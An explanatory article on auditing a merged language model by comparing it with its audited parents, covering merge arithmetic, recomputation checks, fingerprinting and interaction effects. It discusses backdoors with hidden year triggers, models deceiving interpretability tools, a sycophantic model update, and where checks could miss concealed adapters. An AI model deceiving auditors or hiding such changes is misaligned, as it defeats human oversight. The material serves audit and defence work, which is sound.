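# Auditing a merged AI model by comparing it with its audited parents

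## What does an audit of the parents give the auditor of a merged model?

A merged model is a neural network made by combining the weights of two or more existing models, usually without further training. The practice grew out of averaging snapshots of a single training run, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes it as a mainstream part of developing large language models. The models that go into a merge are called its parents. They are usually versions of the same base model that different developers have fine-tuned for different purposes.

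If auditors have already examined each parent, the auditor of the merged model starts with the parents' weight files and audit results, which the auditor of an unknown model would lack. The auditor may also have the merge recipe, which consists of the parents, method, coefficients, settings and random seed that produce the merged file. How much of the parents' audits still applies to the merged model depends on how the merge changed the weights.

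### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplication by large matrices, whose entries are called weights. A large model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights in small steps so that the model predicts its training text better. Pre-training, the first and most expensive round, uses a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more specific set, such as medical questions, or dangerous requests paired with refusals.

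Full fine-tuning lets every weight move, so each fine-tuned model is a complete new copy. For GPT-3, with its 175 billion weights, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, put the size of such a copy at 350 gigabytes. Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original matrix W₀ untouched and trains two thin matrices beside it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)·B·A

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is far smaller than d and k, and the constant α sets how strongly the change acts. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged base model. A square matrix of GPT-3's width, 12,288, has about 151 million entries, while a rank-4 pair B and A for it has 98,304. Hu and colleagues cut the stored file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by training such pairs for only two kinds of matrix in each layer.

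The set of trained pairs is called an adapter. Its user can keep it as a separate file, or calculate W once and save the result as ordinary weights, in which case the model runs exactly as fast as the base model. (Practitioners call the second option "merging the adapter", although only one parent is involved.) The constant α matters to an auditor because halving it halves the whole change to the weights, so the resulting model is no longer the one the auditors tested, even though B and A are identical.

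### How people merge models

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave merging its usual notation. Subtract the base model's weights from a parent's weights, entry by entry, and the result is the parent's task vector, τ. For a parent made with LoRA, the task vector of each adapted matrix is simply (α/r)·B·A. Adding λ·τ to the base model gives back the base model when λ is 0 and the parent when λ is 1. A linear merge adds several task vectors at once:

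M = W₀ + Σ λᵢ·τᵢ

Ilharco and colleagues mostly used a single coefficient for the whole sum and chose it by testing on held-out data. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing* (2025) uses a more general form, with a separate λᵢ for each parent.

If a weight is 1.00 in the base model, 1.20 in parent A and 0.90 in parent B, its entries in the task vectors are +0.20 and −0.10. With coefficients of 0.5 each, the merged weight is 1.00 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 1.05. This is also the plain average of the two parents' values, because the coefficients sum to 1.

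People merge models mostly because it takes few resources. A merge needs no training data and little more than arithmetic on files. The merged model takes as much computation to run as one parent, whereas an ensemble, which combines the answers of several models, requires running them all. Merging also lets people reuse models that others have published. Ilharco and colleagues found 427 compatible models on Hugging Face, the main public repository of model files, and added these models' task vectors to their own text classifiers. The best additions raised the average score slightly, from 78.1 to 78.6, with no further training.

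Several popular methods depart from the linear formula. TIES, which Yadav and colleagues published in 2023, handles parents that change a weight in opposite directions. It sets the smallest entries of each task vector to zero, picks for every weight the sign with the larger total magnitude across the parents, and averages only the entries with that sign. In the example, A's +0.20 outweighs B's −0.10, so if neither entry is set to zero and the overall coefficient is 1, the merged weight is 1.20, which includes none of B's change.

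DARE, from Yu and colleagues in 2024, sets a random fraction p of the entries in each task vector to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the expected change the same. With p = 0.5 and coefficients of 0.5, the example weight becomes 0.90, 1.00, 1.10 or 1.20 with equal probability. The average is 1.05, but no single run produces that value, so the random seed belongs in the recipe.

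Spherical interpolation treats the weights of two parents as vectors and moves from one to the other along an arc instead of a straight line, so that the vector does not shrink in between. It multiplies the first parent's weights by sin((1 − t)Ω)/sin Ω and the second's by sin(tΩ)/sin Ω, where Ω is the angle between the vectors and t is the fraction of the arc from the first parent to the merge. The weight vectors of two fine-tunes of one base model point in nearly the same direction, so the arc between them usually lies close to the straight line.

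Adapters add a trap of their own. Someone who wants to average two of them can average the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, which is the linear merge again, or can average the B matrices and the A matrices separately and multiply afterwards. The separate route gives

¼·(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

and the terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁ join half of one adapter to half of the other. Neither audited parent contains them. Both routes go by the name of averaging, so a recipe with the entry "average, 0.5 and 0.5" does not settle which matrices are in the file.

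All of this works far better when the parents share a base model. Networks trained from different starting points may order their internal units differently, so averaging their weights mixes unrelated quantities. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) also covers merges of such networks, which must first be aligned. They have no common base and therefore no task vectors in the sense used here. Parents with a common base stay aligned, and fine-tuning seldom moves their weights far apart. Song and Zheng give a bound for the straight average of two such parents: its loss (its error on some body of data) exceeds the mean of the parents' losses by at most (L/8)·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights and L limits how sharply the loss can curve. This is reassuring to a developer who wants the merge to stay competent, but less so to an auditor, because the bound covers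 only what that loss measures, which leaves out most of what an auditor worries about.

### What the parents' audits establish

An audit is an organised attempt to find out what a model can do, how it tends to behave, and whether either is unacceptable. Some tests measure capability, such as whether the model can write working code to break into a computer or give usable help with a weapon. Others measure disposition, such as whether it flatters, deceives, or drops its refusals when a user rephrases a request. An auditor with access to the weights can also examine the model's internals. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub, 2019) describes the hope of Olah, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI, that developers could inspect what a model had actually learned before deploying it and start again if they disliked what they found. The post adds that this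 works as long as the model is not actively trying to deceive the interpretability tools.

Even a careful audit covers only what somebody thought to test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard research example in which a model behaves normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but follows a hidden harmful policy when it gives 2024. An auditor who never writes 2024 in a prompt will record a clean result. A clean audit of a parent therefore means that the auditors found no fault when they ran their tests on the file they had.

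That file was the parent at full strength. In terms of the two coefficients (λ_A, λ_B), the audit of A covered the point (1, 0) and the audit of B covered (0, 1). An audit of the base model, if there was one, adds (0, 0). The merge in the example is at (0.5, 0.5), which nobody has audited.

The same task vector can produce very different models depending on its coefficient. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments, which raised the share of its outputs containing toxic text from 4.8 percent to 57 percent. When they subtracted the task vector from the base model instead of adding it, the share fell to 0.8 percent, while a random vector of the same size left it at 4.8 percent. The 57 percent figure is for a coefficient of 1, and a model with a coefficient of 0.5 would not necessarily fall at the midpoint of about 31 percent. The experiment scaled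 a single vector and did not combine two parents.

The same paper reports capability figures for real merges. Ilharco and colleagues added the task vectors of image classifiers in pairs and found that the merged models kept on average 98.9 percent of the accuracy that the separate parents had on their own tasks. The best result with all eight task vectors in one model was 91.2 percent. These figures come from image models of 2022 and are averages over the skills that the parents' developers trained for, so they give no reason to think that refusals, honesty or resistance to manipulation survive a merge at a similar rate.

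Two acceptable parents can produce a merge that may be unsafe. Suppose parent A has extensive knowledge of dangerous chemistry and has been thoroughly trained to refuse to share it. Parent B is a cooking assistant with no refusal training, which passed its audit because it has no dangerous knowledge. A merge at 0.5 and 0.5 keeps half of the weight change that made A refuse. It also keeps some of A's knowledge, or all of it if that knowledge came from the base model. The auditor has to test the merged model to find out whether it refuses. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, point to results suggesting that fine-tuning can mask a capability in a way that is easy to reverse. This gives some reason to take the case seriously, although those results concern single fine-tunes and not merges.

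The auditor therefore inherits useful evidence about each parent as it was before merging. The parents' results provide a baseline for the merged model's results on the same tests, and the test material can be reused. A known flaw in a parent is a good first thing to look for in the merged model. But none of this evidence is a finding about the merged model itself. Drawing such a finding from it requires a further premise about how far the merged model's behaviour follows from that of its parents.

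### Reviewing only the change

The idea of auditing a model by comparing it with another is older than the current interest in merging. In a note from Anthropic, Lindsey and colleagues credit OpenAI's Clarity team with first stating the problem in 2018. Hubinger's November 2019 post, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, gives an early public description of model diffing as a way to compare models systematically and find what differs at the level of high-level concepts. The intended use was to follow a single model through its training. A short LessWrong entry traces the phrase "model diffing" to that post and its spread to the note by Lindsey and colleagues.

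The name "diff" comes from software, where a diff tool lists the lines of a program that differ from the previous version so that a colleague can review them. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) argues that nobody would read a million lines of code to approve an update that changed fifty, and compares auditing a new model from scratch to being given all million lines and told to find the security flaws. The post also compares the auditor to an encyclopaedia editor who checks only the new entries, on the grounds that any new errors must be there.

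The analogy is reasonable for a single fine-tune of a trusted model, and Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning leaves most of a model's internal structure in place. It holds less well for a merge. A linear merge rewrites every passage of the encyclopaedia on which the parents disagree, as a compromise between their versions, instead of adding separate entries, so the "changed lines" may be most of the file. Merging models is more like combining two branches of a program. The combined program can fail even when both branches worked and colleagues had reviewed and approved each one, so programmers test it again.

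Unlike a line of code, a weight that has moved from 1.20 to 1.05 is not readable, so researchers also compare models' activations and outputs. Subtracting one weight file from another is exact, takes little compute and covers every input the model could receive, but it produces billions of unlabelled numbers. An auditor can instead give both models the same text and compare their activations, the vectors that they compute inside each layer for each token. Comparing only the outputs requires no access to the weight files. Barez and colleagues describe a method in which a language model reads many pairs of answers and proposes, in plain words, how the two models differ. Activations and outputs are closer to behaviour than weights are, but they reveal differences only on the text that the auditor chose to run, so both comparisons can miss a behaviour with a rare trigger.

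Anthropic says its tool for comparing two models' internal features can flag thousands of candidates in a single comparison, and that only a small fraction of them may correspond to a real risk. Barez and colleagues add that a feature seemingly found in only one model may exist in the other in a slightly different form, and they advise treating every such finding as a hypothesis. Anthropic compared models from different developers, and neither source reports a test on a merged model.

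### Which model to subtract

The reference model is the model that an auditor subtracts from the model under audit or runs beside it. For an ordinary update, the obvious choice is the previous version. OpenAI's GPT-4o became noticeably sycophantic after an update in April 2025, and Anthropic suggests that comparing it with the version before might have flagged the change. A merged model has at least three possible reference models, the base model and each of the two parents, and comparing it with each gives different results.

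In the example the merged weight is 1.05. It lies 0.05 above the base model, 0.15 below parent A and 0.15 above parent B. To see what these numbers contain, let A now stand for the weights of parent A and no longer for a LoRA matrix. By definition A = W₀ + τ_A, and the merge is M = W₀ + λ_A·τ_A + λ_B·τ_B. Subtracting one from the other removes W₀ and leaves

M − A = (λ_A − 1)·τ_A + λ_B·τ_B

The term with τ_B is what the merge added from B. The term with τ_A is the part of A's training that the merge removed, and its coefficient is negative whenever λ_A is below 1. For the example weight, the τ_A term is −0.5 × 0.20 = −0.10 and the τ_B term is 0.5 × (−0.10) = −0.05. Two thirds of the difference from A therefore comes from reducing the effect of A's training, and one third comes from adding B's.

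| Reference model | Difference | Part from A's task vector | Part from B's task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (1.00) | +0.05 | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| Parent A (1.20) | −0.15 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Parent B (0.90) | +0.15 | +0.10 | +0.05 |

M − A reflects both what B contributed and how much the merge weakened A, so an auditor who reads it as B's contribution alone will misread it. If the comparison with A shows a greater willingness to answer medical questions, the cause could be B's medical training or the loss of some of A's caution, and the remedies are different. The difference of −0.15 alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of cause, because coefficients of 0.25 for A and 0 for B would also give a merged weight of 1.05, and hence the same difference, with no contribution from B. Subtracting A isolates B's contribution only when λ_A is exactly 1, because the term for the weakening of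 A is then zero.

Subtracting the base model avoids this confusion, because each parent's task vector is then multiplied only by its own coefficient. However, if the parents moved a weight in opposite directions, their changes can cancel. Had B's entry been −0.20 instead of −0.10, the merged weight would have been exactly 1.00, and an auditor searching for changes from the base model would have missed a weight that both developers' training had moved. The base model may also never have been audited itself. The parents' audits covered it only after fine-tuning, so the comparison would start from a model less well examined than either parent.

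The size of the difference also doesn't show which reference is the right one. Ilharco and colleagues found that the task vectors of their image models were close to orthogonal, meaning that they pointed in nearly unrelated directions, except where the tasks were similar. If two task vectors are exactly orthogonal and both coefficients are 0.5, the merged model is the same distance, ½·√(‖τ_A‖² + ‖τ_B‖²), from parent A, parent B and the base model they both came from.

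An auditor who has the base model and both parents of a linear merge can calculate the two terms of M − A and study them separately. One term represents the weakening of A and the other the addition of B, and the recipe supplies the coefficients. TIES and DARE drop some entries and keep others, so the split differs from weight to weight, but anyone with the files and the recipe can still work it out. This clean separation applies only to the weights. Within a single matrix multiplication, the contributions to the output also add up, but the next layer receives an input that both changes have already altered, and from there on the effects of A and B can depend on each other.

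The auditor can also recompute the merge from its declared recipe and subtract the result from the delivered model. If the recipe is true, the difference should be almost zero, and whatever remains did not come from the declared merge of the audited parents.

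## Is the file really the declared merge of the audited parents?

The recomputation gap is the difference between the delivered weights and the recomputed merge. Rounding, an error in the recipe, or undeclared training can each cause this gap.

### Repeating the merge

The auditor first confirms that the parents are the files that were audited. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string, and in practice no two different files give the same string. If the earlier auditors recorded each parent's hash, a matching hash shows that the file is the one they audited. A matching name is not enough, because a model's owner can replace the files behind it. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026), a study of merging public adapters, gives part of each adapter's hash so that others can identify the same files after an update. For a parent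 made of a base model plus an adapter, the auditor needs the hashes of both, and also of the small settings file that contains α.

Next, the auditor should run the recipe with the same merging software and subtract the result from the delivered weights one tensor at a time. (A tensor is a named block of numbers in a weight file, usually one matrix.) A change confined to one matrix out of hundreds would barely affect a single total for the whole file. The auditor should also compare the lists of tensors in the two files, because subtraction cannot reveal a tensor that only the delivered file contains.

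The pattern of the gap often indicates its cause. In the running example, coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 give a merged weight of 1.05. If the delivered weight is 1.09, the gap is 0.04, which is 0.2 times parent A's entry of 0.20. If the gap at every other weight is also 0.2 times A's entry, the developer used a coefficient of 0.7 for A. A gap in only a few matrices looks more like an edit or an extra adapter. If the gap is spread over the whole file and follows neither task vector, further training is more likely.

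*Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026) reports a check of this kind from the development of Occamy-1.0, a 35-billion-weight model for office work. The team averaged two fine-tuned versions of one model. Because the two files could arrange the same matrices differently, the team first converted them to a common layout and confirmed that the matrices corresponded using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The merging code added the weights in 32-bit precision and converted the sums back to the parents' format. The team then independently recomputed a sample of the tensors and required them to match the stored file exactly.

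The procedure guards well against errors in writing the file, but an auditor looking for concealed changes would need to compare every tensor. Sampling 50 of the 224 matrices will miss a change confined to two of them about 60 percent of the time, and comparing all 224 takes little computation. After the merge, the Accio Team trained the model further by reinforcement learning, which raised its score on Claw-Eval, a test of office tasks, from 79.2 to 82.2. The exact agreement therefore holds for an intermediate file, and an auditor should expect the released Occamy-1.0 to differ from the recomputed merge.

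### What a zero gap proves

If the gap is exactly zero in every tensor and the lists of tensors match, the delivered weights are the declared merge of the audited parents. Nobody trained the model after merging it or added an undeclared adapter, unless they later undid the change. This result covers only the weights, so the auditor also has to compare the hashes of the tokenizer, the settings and the template that formats a conversation, which are separate files.

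A gap of zero is no evidence about how the merged model behaves. The merge of the chemistry model with the cooking assistant has a gap of zero whether or not it still refuses dangerous requests. If a parent's auditors missed a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger), the merged model can inherit it and still have a gap of zero.

A large gap also doesn't always mean that the behaviour has changed. A developer can reorder a network's internal units consistently, which rearranges the weights in the file without changing the function they compute. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, did this to two unmerged models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The cosine similarity between the original and reordered weights fell to 0.04 and 0.09, where identical weights would score 1. An auditor who finds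 a gap that large should check for reordered units before suspecting new training.

### Rounding and small changes

Developers commonly store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 1 and 2, the format can represent only multiples of 1/128, so it rounds the merged weight of 1.05 to 1.046875. The rounding error is at most half a step, or 0.0039, which is about 0.4 percent of a weight just above 1. The steps shrink for smaller weights, so the relative limit stays the same.

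Fine-tuning can change a weight by less than the bfloat16 rounding error. The weakest of the four adapters that Aharon and colleagues merged changed the model by a total norm of 1.07, where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Spread evenly over 700 million weights, this is 1.07/√(7 × 10⁸), or about 0.00004 per weight. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.00012 apart, so the rounding error can reach 0.00006.

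An auditor who repeats the rounding exactly can still detect an undeclared adapter of this size. A correctly declared file then has a gap of zero, while a shift of 0.00004 moves about one weight in three to a neighbouring value, producing hundreds of millions of non-zero entries. If the auditor's software rounds at a different stage from the developer's, for instance after each parent instead of once at the end, weights in a correctly declared file will often be one step apart too, and no single entry will distinguish rounding from training. The overall pattern may still differ, since an adapter's change has low rank and rounding errors are scattered. A recipe should therefore state the software version and the precision of each step. Otherwise, the auditor will have to accept a gap of "almost zero", which could hide a real fine-tune.

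### Estimating missing coefficients

A developer may name the parents but not the coefficients. If the merge is linear, the auditor can calculate the coefficients, because each weight gives an equation and there are only a few unknowns. The example weight gives 0.05 = 0.20·λ_A − 0.10·λ_B, which both (0.5, 0.5) and (0.25, 0) satisfy. Suppose A raised a second weight by 0.10, B raised it by 0.30 and the merge raised it by 0.20. The pair (0.5, 0.5) fits this weight too, but (0.25, 0) would have raised it by only 0.025.

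With billions of slightly rounded weights no pair fits perfectly, so the auditor uses least squares and picks the coefficients that minimise

‖(M − W₀) − λ_A·τ_A − λ_B·τ_B‖²

If the task vectors are orthogonal, the coefficient for A is ⟨M − W₀, τ_A⟩/‖τ_A‖². The angle brackets mean multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products.

In *modelDNA*, which presents a tool for tracing where models come from, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) explain why the fit has to use task vectors. The raw weights of models that share a base have cosine similarities of 0.99 or more, so a regression on them has nearly identical columns and returns noise. If the coefficients of the base and the parents must sum to 1, the base's coefficient is 1 − λ_A − λ_B, and the problem becomes the task-vector fit above. The tool samples about half a million entries for each type of matrix. In tests on merges with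 published recipes, it recovered the layer-by-layer mix of a spherical merge with a correlation of 0.999.

If one parent is a fine-tune of the other, their task vectors may be too similar for the fit to separate their contributions. The tool warns when the vectors' correlation exceeds 0.95. Undeclared training can also look like a larger merge coefficient. For example, if a developer trains the merged model further on A's data and the weights move along τ_A, the fit returns a higher λ_A.

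TIES and DARE make the coefficients less informative. Bin Adil and Aamir argue that the entries these methods drop mostly enlarge the unexplained remainder without biasing the fitted coefficients, and their estimates came within 0.011 of the published values for a merge that combined the two methods. But an auditor looking for undeclared changes needs a small remainder. With a drop rate of 0.5, DARE replaces each entry of a task vector with either zero or twice its value, so each entry differs from its original value by that value's full size. The remainder is then as large as the scaled task vectors, and the auditor could miss a sizeable undeclared adapter in it.

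To recompute a TIES merge, an auditor needs the fraction of entries that the developer kept, and could find this number by trial and error. To recompute a DARE merge, the auditor needs the random seed and software that draws random numbers in the same order. Without the seed, the auditor can still run a weaker test, which is to check whether each weight has a value that DARE allows. The example weight can take only four values, so a delivered value of 1.05, which is not one of them, would contradict the recipe. When the changes are as small as the rounding steps, the four values become hard to distinguish and the test is less useful.

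### Checking the adapters before the merge

A merge can match its recipe exactly and still contain a part that should not have been included. Aharon and colleagues propose two checks for an adapter before it is merged. The adapter's settings file must name the exact base model the developer is merging into, and the total norm of the adapter's change must exceed 1.0. Two adapters offered for Llama 3.1 failed. One was a "code" adapter with a norm of 0.02, which left the model practically unchanged. The other had a norm of 46, but its settings file named Llama 3, a different version of the model.

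To see how common such problems are, the researchers took 80 public adapters at random from search results on Hugging Face, half for a Llama 3.1 model and half for version 0.3 of a Mistral model. Six (7.5 percent) passed both checks, all of them for Llama. Of the 62 adapters that loaded, 41 named a different base model and 11 had a norm near zero. The 7.5 percent estimates how often an adapter would pass if someone picked it from a search page without reading its settings file. It doesn't mean the other 92.5 percent are defective, because many of the mismatched adapters were made for version 0.1 or 0.2 of Mistral and may work well there.

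An ablation shows how much damage one mismatch can do. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, the unmerged Llama model scored 70.7 percent. Adding four adapters that had passed the checks, each at full strength, lowered the score by 9.2 points. When the researchers replaced two of the four with the two defective adapters, the loss grew to 21.7 points. The adapter for the wrong base caused nearly all of the extra loss. Adding it alone to the original four lowered the score from 61.5 to 38.1 percent, while adding the near-empty adapter instead lowered it only to 61.2. Each figure is from a single run, but the standard error of about 1.3 points is far too small to explain the drop.

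Recomputing any of these merges would have given a gap of zero, and a short behavioural test would not have helped much either. On ten short prompts, the model with the wrong-base adapter chose the same next token as the unmodified model 80 percent of the time, which is within the range of 60 to 80 percent for the four sound adapters. The settings file revealed the mismatch, but the check only compares names, so a false entry would pass it. This is another reason to record the hash of the base model on which the parent's auditors ran their tests.

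A merge of sound adapters is not necessarily sound. Aharon and colleagues merged the same four adapters in five ways and also measured performance on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, and MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems. The MagMax method keeps the largest of the parents' changes for each weight.

| Merge of the four sound adapters | GSM8K | HumanEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
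| No merge | 70.7% | 62.8% | 15.4% |
| Sum at full strength | 60.3% | 44.5% | 14.2% |
| Sum at half strength | 70.5% | 56.1% | 17.0% |
| TIES | 71.2% | 54.3% | 17.2% |
| DARE | 62.2% | 45.7% | 14.4% |
| MagMax | 68.5% | 52.4% | 16.8% |

The full-strength merge scored 61.5 percent on GSM8K in the ablation, which the researchers ran later with newer test software. Halving the coefficients restored the GSM8K score almost completely, partly because none of the adapters clearly improved GSM8K by itself, so a merge that changed the model less had an advantage. HumanEval scores fell under every method. With two sound adapters on the Mistral model, the half-strength sum again scored close to the unmerged model on GSM8K, 0.6 points below it, while the full-strength sum scored 5.1 points below.

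On a small set of GSM8K problems, the researchers also found that a coefficient of −0.5 for the mathematics adapter beat the positive values they tried. On the full test, this merge did better than the full-strength sum but worse than the half-strength sum. An auditor who estimates coefficients should therefore allow negative values.

Aharon and colleagues call their checks "necessary but not sufficient". An adapter that passes may be weak, or it may have a high norm and contain a backdoor or a jailbreak. They regard backdoors and jailbreaks as a separate safety problem.

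### When the recipe or a parent is missing

Often the auditor has much less information. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a measurement that more than 60 percent of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. Fingerprinting methods can help find the likely parents. A fingerprint is a compact summary of a model's weights or activations that should stay similar when someone modifies the model and differ for an unrelated model.

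Several groups have tested fingerprints on EvoLLM-JP-7B, a merge of a Japanese model and two mathematics models. Tang and colleagues measured how strongly each layer changes the activations for 200 test texts and found similarities of 0.80 to 0.81 with the three parents, above their threshold of 0.5. In *ATTNDIFF*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared how a model's attention shifts when one word of a prompt changes and found similarities of 0.96 to nearly 1. In both papers, the plain cosine similarity between the merge's weights and each parent's weights was about 0.999.

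High scores like these mean little unless unrelated models score low. Zhang and colleagues report similarities below 0.22 for unrelated families. But when Tang and colleagues ran the same method on 672 unrelated pairs, the average similarity was 0.751, and the method rejected only 28.6 percent of the pairs at a threshold of 0.5. Tang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which rejected all the pairs, but they also identify a plausible cause. The similarity measure Zhang and colleagues use can give scores that are far too high when there are few test texts and many numbers per text. It gave 0.976 for two sets of random vectors, and a standard correction reduced this to 0.001.

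A fingerprint that separates unrelated families perfectly may still fail to identify the parents of a merge. The three parents of EvoLLM-JP-7B all descend from Mistral 7B, so another descendant that was never in the merge could also have a weight cosine close to 1 with it. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) report in *FNF* that their fingerprint, which looks for groups of neurons that activate together, identifies the origins of EvoLLM-JP-7B. They argue that merging mixes the parents' signals linearly, so a standard signal-separation technique can recover them. This explanation is weaker than the reported match, because merging mixes the weights linearly but generally not the activations beyond the first layers.

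The least-squares fit is better at telling related candidates apart because it first subtracts the base they share. Bin Adil and Aamir measure how much the unexplained remainder shrinks when the fit uses several parents instead of the best single one. This reduction is close to 1 for an exact merge and about 0.4 for a merge with later fine-tuning. An ordinary fine-tune of one candidate still reaches about 0.25, because adding an irrelevant second parent always improves the fit slightly. Their tool reports a merge at 0.30 or above, which is only slightly below the value for models that, like Occamy-1.0, were trained further after the merge.

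All of these methods compare the model with a list of candidates. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that tests the candidates in turn, excludes those that appear unrelated, and returns a set that has a chosen probability, such as 95 percent, of containing every true relative on the list. The paper recommends it as a screening step before more expensive verification. If the set includes a model that the developer did not declare, the auditor has a reason to ask for that model's file and repeat the fit with it. The procedure cannot identify a private parent that is not on the list.

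## How far does a merged model's behaviour follow from its parents' behaviour?

When the recomputation gap is zero, every weight in the merged model comes from the base model and the parents' task vectors. The merged model can still do something that neither parent does, because a network's output is not a sum of separate contributions from its weights.

Suppose one small part of a network multiplies two weights, u and v, both zero in the base model. Parent A's training moved u to 1, and parent B's training moved v to 1. The product is zero in the base model and both parents, but in a merge with coefficients of 0.5 it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

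Language models are full of such products, because each layer acts on the output of the layer before it. Say that A changed an early matrix W₁ by D_A and B changed a later matrix W₂ by D_B. Leaving out the nonlinear steps in between, the merged model multiplies its input by

(W₂ + λ_B·D_B)(W₁ + λ_A·D_A) = W₂W₁ + λ_A·W₂D_A + λ_B·D_BW₁ + λ_A·λ_B·D_BD_A

A's auditors tested a model with the term W₂D_A, and B's auditors tested one with D_BW₁. The product D_BD_A appears only in the merge.

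### The interaction term

The same split works for any behaviour that an auditor can score with a number. Let f be the score, for instance the log-odds that the model refuses a certain request (the logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of not refusing). If the weights move from W₀ by a small amount d, a second-order expansion gives

f(W₀ + d) ≈ f(W₀) + gᵀd + ½·dᵀHd

The gradient g gives the rate at which f changes with each weight. The Hessian H has one entry for every pair of weights, which gives how much a change in one of them alters the effect of changing the other. In a linear merge d = λ_A·τ_A + λ_B·τ_B, and multiplying out gives

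f(M) − f(W₀) ≈ E_A + E_B + λ_A·λ_B·τ_AᵀHτ_B

where E_A = λ_A·gᵀτ_A + ½·λ_A²·τ_AᵀHτ_A, and E_B is the same expression for B. E_A is the effect that A's task vector would have by itself at coefficient λ_A. The last term is the interaction, the part of the merged model's behaviour that the parents' separate effects do not add up to. In the example with u and v, both separate effects are zero and the interaction is 0.25.

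For a model with 7 billion weights, H has 49 billion billion entries, which is too many to write out. But the interaction is a single number for each score, and an auditor can measure it by testing the base model, the base model with each task vector added alone at its merge coefficient, and the merged model.

The parents' audits do not give even E_A, because the auditors tested A at a coefficient of 1. Suppose A's training raised the log-odds of refusal by 4. If the whole rise comes from the gradient term, half of the task vector gives a rise of 2. If the gradient and curvature terms contribute 2 each, half of it gives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and if they contribute 6 and −2, it gives 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. The auditor can measure the actual rise by testing A at half strength, but testing A alone, at any strength, does not show how A's change interacts with B's.

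A merge of n parents has n separate effects and n(n − 1)/2 pairwise interactions, so two parents have 1 interaction and twelve have 66. Averaging more parents shrinks each interaction, but not necessarily their sum. With coefficients of 1/n, the sum is (n − 1)/(2n) times the average value of τ_iᵀHτ_j, which is a quarter of that average for two parents and nearly half for many. A third-order expansion would add effects that depend on three parents at once, and twelve parents form 220 groups of three.

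### When the effects nearly add up

The expansion is usable only because the parents share a base model, which keeps them and the merge close to the same starting point. Song and Zheng review evidence that fine-tunes of one base are usually "linearly mode connected", meaning that the loss along the straight line between two of them never rises much above that of the worse one. Additivity is a stronger condition, because the loss can stay low along the whole line while particular answers change in ways that can't be predicted from either model.

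Halving the length of both task vectors would halve the gradient terms but reduce the interaction to a quarter. This is why merges of lightly fine-tuned parents tend to be less surprising than merges of heavily trained ones.

Task vectors can interact even when they are orthogonal, so orthogonality is less reassuring than it seems. The changes to u and v in the example are exactly orthogonal, yet they interact. If f curved equally in every direction, H would be a multiple of the identity matrix and the interaction would vanish whenever τ_A and τ_B were orthogonal, but real networks curve far more in some directions than in others.

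Whether two task vectors appear to interact also depends on the score used. Suppose the log-odds of a harmful answer are −4 in the base model, and each of the two task vectors adds 3 at its merge coefficient. Without any interaction, the merged model has log-odds of +2. The base model then gives the harmful answer 2 percent of the time, each task vector alone raises this to 27 percent, and the merge raises it to 88 percent. An auditor who added up the changes in probability would expect only 52 percent.

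### What the interference bounds cover

Moayedikia (2026), in *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models*, derives a limit on how much worse a merge can be than a parent at that parent's own task. The expansion starts from parent A instead of the base model, so d is now the difference M − A. If L_A is the loss on A's task, then

L_A(M) − L_A(A) ≤ ½·dᵀH_A d + ε·‖d‖ + (ρ/6)·‖d‖³

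H_A is the Hessian of that loss at A. The constant ε bounds the gradient at A, which would be zero if training had reached an exact minimum, and ρ bounds how fast the curvature changes. The proof assumes that the loss is smooth in a region containing the base model, the parents and the merge. If the loss is exactly quadratic and A is at its minimum, the last two terms are zero and the first equals the extra loss.

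This bound covers more than the interaction, because its first term also includes the performance lost by weakening A and by applying B's change to a network tuned for A's task. Moayedikia constructs orthogonal task vectors that merge badly because B moves the weights in a direction to which A's task is very sensitive. Moayedikia also constructs parallel task vectors that merge almost without loss because the task is insensitive to changes along their common direction. Orthogonality is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a merge to keep its parents' performance.

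Moayedikia tested the bound on a classifier with 15 weights, small enough to compute every quantity exactly, and it held in all 40 cases. The curvature term alone differed from the true extra loss by a median of 14 percent when the merge added half of the second task vector to the first parent, and by a median of 22 percent when it added the whole vector.

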